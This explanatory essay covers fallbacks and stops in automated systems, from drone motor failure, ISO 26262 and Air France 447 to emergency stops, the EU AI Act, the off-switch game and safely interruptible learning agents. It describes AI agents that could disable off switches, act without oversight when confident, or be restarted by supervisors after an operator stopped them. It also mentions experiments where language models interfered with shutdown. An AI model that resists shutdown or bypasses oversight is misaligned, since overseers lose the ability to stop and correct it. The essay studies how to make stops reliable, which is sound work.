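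In Robohub's *quadrocopter failsafe algorithm recovery after propeller loss*, Mueller argues that his algorithm could make drones with four rotors suitable for safety-critical work without extra rotors, which add weight and reduce the payload. This is true for the loss of a propeller, but the drone then spins and may be unable to finish its task. For example, a camera that needs a steady view is useless on a spinning drone, so for filming the drone is fail-safe at best, even though its flight remains controlled.

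### Continue, land or cut the power

PX4's *Motor Failure Recovery*, a documentation page for an open-source drone autopilot, lists three settings users can choose for the failure of one motor. The default setting reports the failure and otherwise ignores it. Another stops using the failed motor and, on a hexacopter, also stops the opposite motor. The four remaining rotors can balance the drone but can't control yaw independently of tilt.

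The third setting runs the opposite motor in reverse, by default at an assumed 40% of its forward thrust. This addresses the weakness that Du and colleagues found. If rotor 5 can pull downwards as well as push upwards, its range no longer ends at zero lift, and the drone can make corrections in both directions. The setting is meant to restore the control lost with the failed rotor, provided that the motor can reverse quickly enough.

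All of this requires knowing which motor has failed. Du and colleagues assumed that the controller knew, and Mueller and D'Andrea left fault detection for later work. *Quadrotor Three-Motor Emergency Landing*, an experiment described on the PX4 forum, compares the motor that the experimenter disabled with the one the software stopped using. If motor 1 fails and the software stops using motor 4, the drone has lost two motors, even though a log might show that the fallback started correctly.

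If the drone can still control its height, tilt and yaw, it can keep flying for a while, but it should usually land soon because another failure could make it lose control. If it has lost only yaw control, it can still make a controlled landing, as the quadrotor in the forum experiment does by immediately entering its landing mode. If it can no longer control its height and tilt, the running rotors may drive it sideways into people, so cutting the power is better.

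PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration* describes a stop in which the autopilot turns off all its controllers and sets its outputs to fixed values, which can open a parachute. Without a parachute, a drone that loses power at 50 metres hits the ground after about 3.2 seconds at 31 m/s (113 km/h), ignoring air resistance. Its speed and the wind roughly determine where it lands. A fallback with limited control is therefore preferable to cutting the power as long as it can still control where the drone lands.

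### How many people could avoid the harm

When automation fails with a person on board, the outcome may depend on that person even if the actuators work perfectly. The car standard ISO 26262 sorts malfunctions into four classes by how many drivers or other people involved could avoid harm.

| Class | Description | Share of people who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage |
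| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more, but less than 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Engineers combine the controllability class with the severity of the possible injuries and how often the car is in the situation to determine how strict the safety requirements are, on a scale from A to D. For a fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. An engineer who overestimates drivers' ability to control the car therefore also relaxes the requirements for preventing the fault.

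These percentages are hard to confirm by experiment. If 20 out of 20 drivers in a simulator cope with a fault, the true share could be as low as 86% (at 95% confidence). A test needs 29 successes without a failure to show that the share is at least 90%, and 299 to show that it is at least 99%. The drivers in a simulator may also be more alert than someone whose car has been driving itself for two hours.

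The same fault can belong to different controllability classes depending on whether the system stops at once or falls back for a while. Suppose that 50% of distracted drivers can take over a car safely within 3 seconds and 95% can do so within 10. The malfunction is in C3 if the steering automation switches itself off and leaves them 3 seconds to take over, but in C2 if a fallback keeps the car in its lane for 10 seconds while it alerts the driver.

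A fallback can make it harder for a person to take over if it hides the problem. Suppose a fault makes the steering pull harder and harder to the left, and the automation compensates without a warning. The driver notices nothing until the automation reaches its limit and switches off, and then must suddenly counter the full pull. A fallback helps the person taking over only if it shows them early what it is doing and how much longer it can continue.

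### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, and it was cruising at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when the captain left the cockpit at around 2:02 a.m. UTC. Two copilots remained at the controls. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, gives the times of what followed:

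- 2:10:05: the measured airspeeds become inconsistent, probably because ice crystals have blocked the pitot probes. The autopilot disconnects.
- About 1 minute 30 seconds later: the captain returns. The aircraft is already in a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.
- 2:14:28: the aircraft hits the sea. Nobody survives.

The electronic flight controls also changed mode when the airspeeds became unreliable. In normal flight, their computers prevent many inputs that could take the aircraft outside its safe limits. The controls fell back to a mode called alternate law, which has fewer of these protections, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The pilots therefore had to start flying by hand just as the aircraft lost some of its protection against their mistakes.

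The pilot who took over moved the controls sharply. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within 10 seconds, and investigators thought the startle effect and the emotional shock of the autopilot disconnection could explain this. In less than a minute, the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure or had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

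BEA found that the crew never recognised the stall and so never took the actions that could have ended it. Its recommendations covered pilot training and cockpit design, among other subjects. In this report's terms, the autopilot stopped and the flight controls were fail-degraded, both as designed. These responses led to a safe outcome only if the pilots could understand the situation and fly the aircraft within seconds.

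The crew of the A330 at Brisbane also lost their airspeed readings, but they had a back-up display and time to work through their procedures, and they landed safely. Two flights are too few to estimate what percentage of pilots would cope, but they show why a controllability class has to specify the situation as well as the fault. The altitude, the displays and the crew's training can matter as much as the missing measurement.

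When an automated system stops by handing over control, it passes the problem to a person, and designers should treat that person as part of the fallback. They need to know how quickly the person can understand the situation, just as they need to know how quickly a standby computer can start. The same applies to someone who receives an AI agent's escalation report or a robotaxi's request for help, but that person also hasn't seen first-hand what happened.

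### Emergency stops and resets

People usually intervene from outside with an emergency stop button. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the stop function to be available at all times and to override every other function and mode of operation, but it must not interfere with equipment for freeing trapped people. The standard treats the button as an addition to guards and other safeguards, since it works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time.

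The rules for leaving the stopped state are just as important. Once someone presses the stop button, the stop command stays in force until a person deliberately resets the device. The reset must only permit a restart, which needs a separate command. If one action both reset and restarted the machine, a worker who released the button at one end of a production line could start the line while a colleague was still inside at the other end.

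*ISO/IEC TS 8200* (2024), a technical specification for automated AI systems, treats a system as controllable if a person or another external agent can intervene in how it functions. It covers how well an outsider can observe the system's state, how the system moves between states, and how control passes from one party to another, including the cost of the transfer and uncertainty during it. Air France 447 shows why it is useful to examine the transfer itself. Control formally passed to the pilots in an instant, but they never gained effective control.

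### Stops and fallbacks in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has rules on both stopping and falling back for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, and safety components of some regulated products. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that overseers be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt a system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

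Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, allows developers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The Act makes the ability to stop part of a requirement, but redundancy is optional. Neither article specifies which takes precedence if a backup plan restarts a system that an overseer has just stopped. A developer has to settle this in the design to comply with Article 14, because a stop that the system itself reverses hardly counts as an interruption.

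Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

### When a fallback defeats a commanded stop

A fallback that restores a function cannot tell by itself whether the function failed or someone stopped it. Suppose a supervisor program restarts an AI agent whenever its heartbeat goes missing:

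1. An operator sees the agent deleting the wrong files and ends its process.
2. The heartbeats stop.
3. The supervisor treats the missing heartbeats as a crash and starts the agent again from its last checkpoint.
4. The agent resumes deleting files.

Majority voting can keep a system running after an operator tries to stop it, even when every part works as designed. If the operator stops only one of three channels, the voter treats that channel as faulty and the other two outvote it. To stop the system, the command has to reach the voter or something after it, such as the power supply to the actuators.

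Redundancy generally makes a system more likely to keep running, even when its operators want it to stop. If each copy of a program has an independent 1% chance of failing to stop on command, the chance that at least one copy keeps running is 3% with three copies and 18% with 20. A single switch that cuts off every copy avoids this, but one false signal from that switch stops the entire system.

This conflict also arises in ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot for drones, which can deliberately end a flight if, for example, the drone leaves a permitted area. Its *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* warns that unless the user selects the termination action, the other fallbacks stay active, and one of them may fly the drone back to a return point. If the user selects it, the termination is irreversible. The autopilot's second processor is also set to terminate the flight if it loses contact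 with the main one, so a crash of the main software can't prevent the stop.

PX4 deliberately makes its response to a failed motor reversible. If the motor's controller starts reporting again, the autopilot puts all the motors back into use. This makes sense after a loose connection, because nobody decided that the motor should stop. It would be wrong for an emergency stop, which should stay in force even if the original fault disappears.

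A commanded stop therefore needs to override any fallback that restores the task. In the AI agent example, the operator's command could set a marker that the supervisor must check before every restart. The marker should survive a reboot, the agent should have no permission to change it, and only a person should be able to clear it. Every other layer that can retry the task or pass it to another model needs to make the same check.

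The stop should not override fallbacks that keep the stopped system safe. An operator who shuts down a reactor still needs the back-up cooling, and a drone's parachute should open after its motors stop. ISO 13850 makes a similar exception for freeing trapped people. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which fallbacks continue the task and which maintain the safe state.

### The off-switch game

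Emergency stop rules assume that the machine has no incentive to stay on. An AI system that plans its actions might avoid being stopped because it couldn't reach its goal while off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when such a system would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

The game has a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action and can take it while bypassing human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good the action is.

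Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with a probability of 0.8 and −20 with a probability of 0.2, while being switched off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, the options have these expected values:

- acting without oversight: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for the human: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Even when a robot expects its action to be beneficial, it should wait for a human to decide whether it may proceed, because the human's veto prevents the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. This gives the robot a reason to preserve its off switch.

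Real overseers make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the human makes the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This exceeds 4 only when e is below one third. If the human is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 2 and the robot does better by acting alone. In this example, wrongly blocking good actions does more damage overall than wrongly allowing bad ones, because good actions are four times as common. Waiting is worse than acting even if the human catches every bad action but blocks more than half of the good ones.

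*The Off-Switch Game* relied on particular assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any distribution of beliefs and errors. It finds that the choice depends on only five statistics, so the argument does not require a bell curve or a particular formula for human mistakes. The argument still depends on how good the human's judgement is.

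### Objections to relying on uncertainty

The robot has a reason to wait because it is uncertain whether the action is good, and that reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. In the table, the gains and losses stay the same and only the probability that the action is good changes.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, perfect human | Waiting is better if the human's error rate is below |
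|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never |

The website Arbital calls a version of this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a robot has learned everything it can from people, it expects to gain nothing more by letting them correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that one could reply that a robot which knows exactly what the human wants doesn't need an off switch. That is right if the robot's knowledge is correct. But people need the switch most when the robot is certain and wrong, and such a robot calculates the same numbers in the bottom row as one that is certain and right.

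Carey makes a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). A programming error in how the robot represents human preferences can remove its reason to obey, because the robot no longer treats a shutdown command as useful information. Carey argues for systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. The Simplex architecture follows a similar principle.

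The human may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who each see only part of the situation. Suppose a robot proposes a change to a program that its overseer can't read. Even a perfectly rational overseer may do little better than chance at judging the change, and with an error rate of 50%, the robot in the first example would do better by acting alone. Giving the overseer better information lowers the error rate and gives the robot more reason to wait, so controllability depends partly on clear reports.

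Defenders of the approach can accept all three objections and still recommend building uncertainty into AI systems. A robot that is uncertain about its goals is easier to stop than one that is certain, if its uncertainty is well founded. But the robot calculates the values of its options itself, using its own estimate of the human's error rate. If the stop must work even when that estimate is wrong, the robot's incentives alone are not enough.

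### Learning from interruptions

A system can also learn to avoid being stopped even if it never reasons about its off switch. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that lead to more reward. If people often interrupt it in a certain situation, it may get less reward there and learn to avoid the situation. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) calls an agent safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

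Suppose a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 10. On half of its trips outside, it starts to rain, and people stop the robot and bring it back, so it gets nothing. Its trips earn 5 on average. A robot that learns from this average will stay indoors, although its owners would rather have it fetch boxes on dry days.

Whether the robot learns this depends on how it updates its estimates. Two common methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, but they measure the second part differently:

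- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action the agent actually takes
- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action available

Here γ is a discount for later rewards, set to 1 in this example. When people stop the robot outside, its next action is the forced return, which has a value of 0. Sarsa includes that value in its updates, so its estimate for a trip outside eventually reaches 5. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, fetching the boxes, so its estimate reaches 10. The Q-learning robot therefore keeps going outside as if nobody would interrupt it, as long as it completes enough trips to learn the value of fetching.

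Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, as they define the term, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They extended the result to idealised agents too complex for any computer to run. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky describes the general idea as having the agent update after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected, so that it learns nothing from the interruption.

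The warehouse robot's indifference to being stopped is also a limitation. It never learns that its owners don't want it outside in the rain, so they have to stop it every time. To change its behaviour, they have to use another method, such as changing the reward. An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect its off switch. If the quickest route through the warehouse damages the switch, the robot will take that route unless its reward discourages it.

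Another objection is that an agent can anticipate an interruption without having experienced one. A system that can predict the consequences of its actions may work out that being stopped would prevent it from finishing a task, even if its learning is not biased by past interruptions. Yudkowsky therefore treats interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the broader problem of building advanced agents that let their creators correct them.

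In experiments, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A harness should therefore be able to end a run without the model's cooperation, by refusing further tool calls, revoking the agent's passwords and access tokens, and stopping any processes the agent has started elsewhere.
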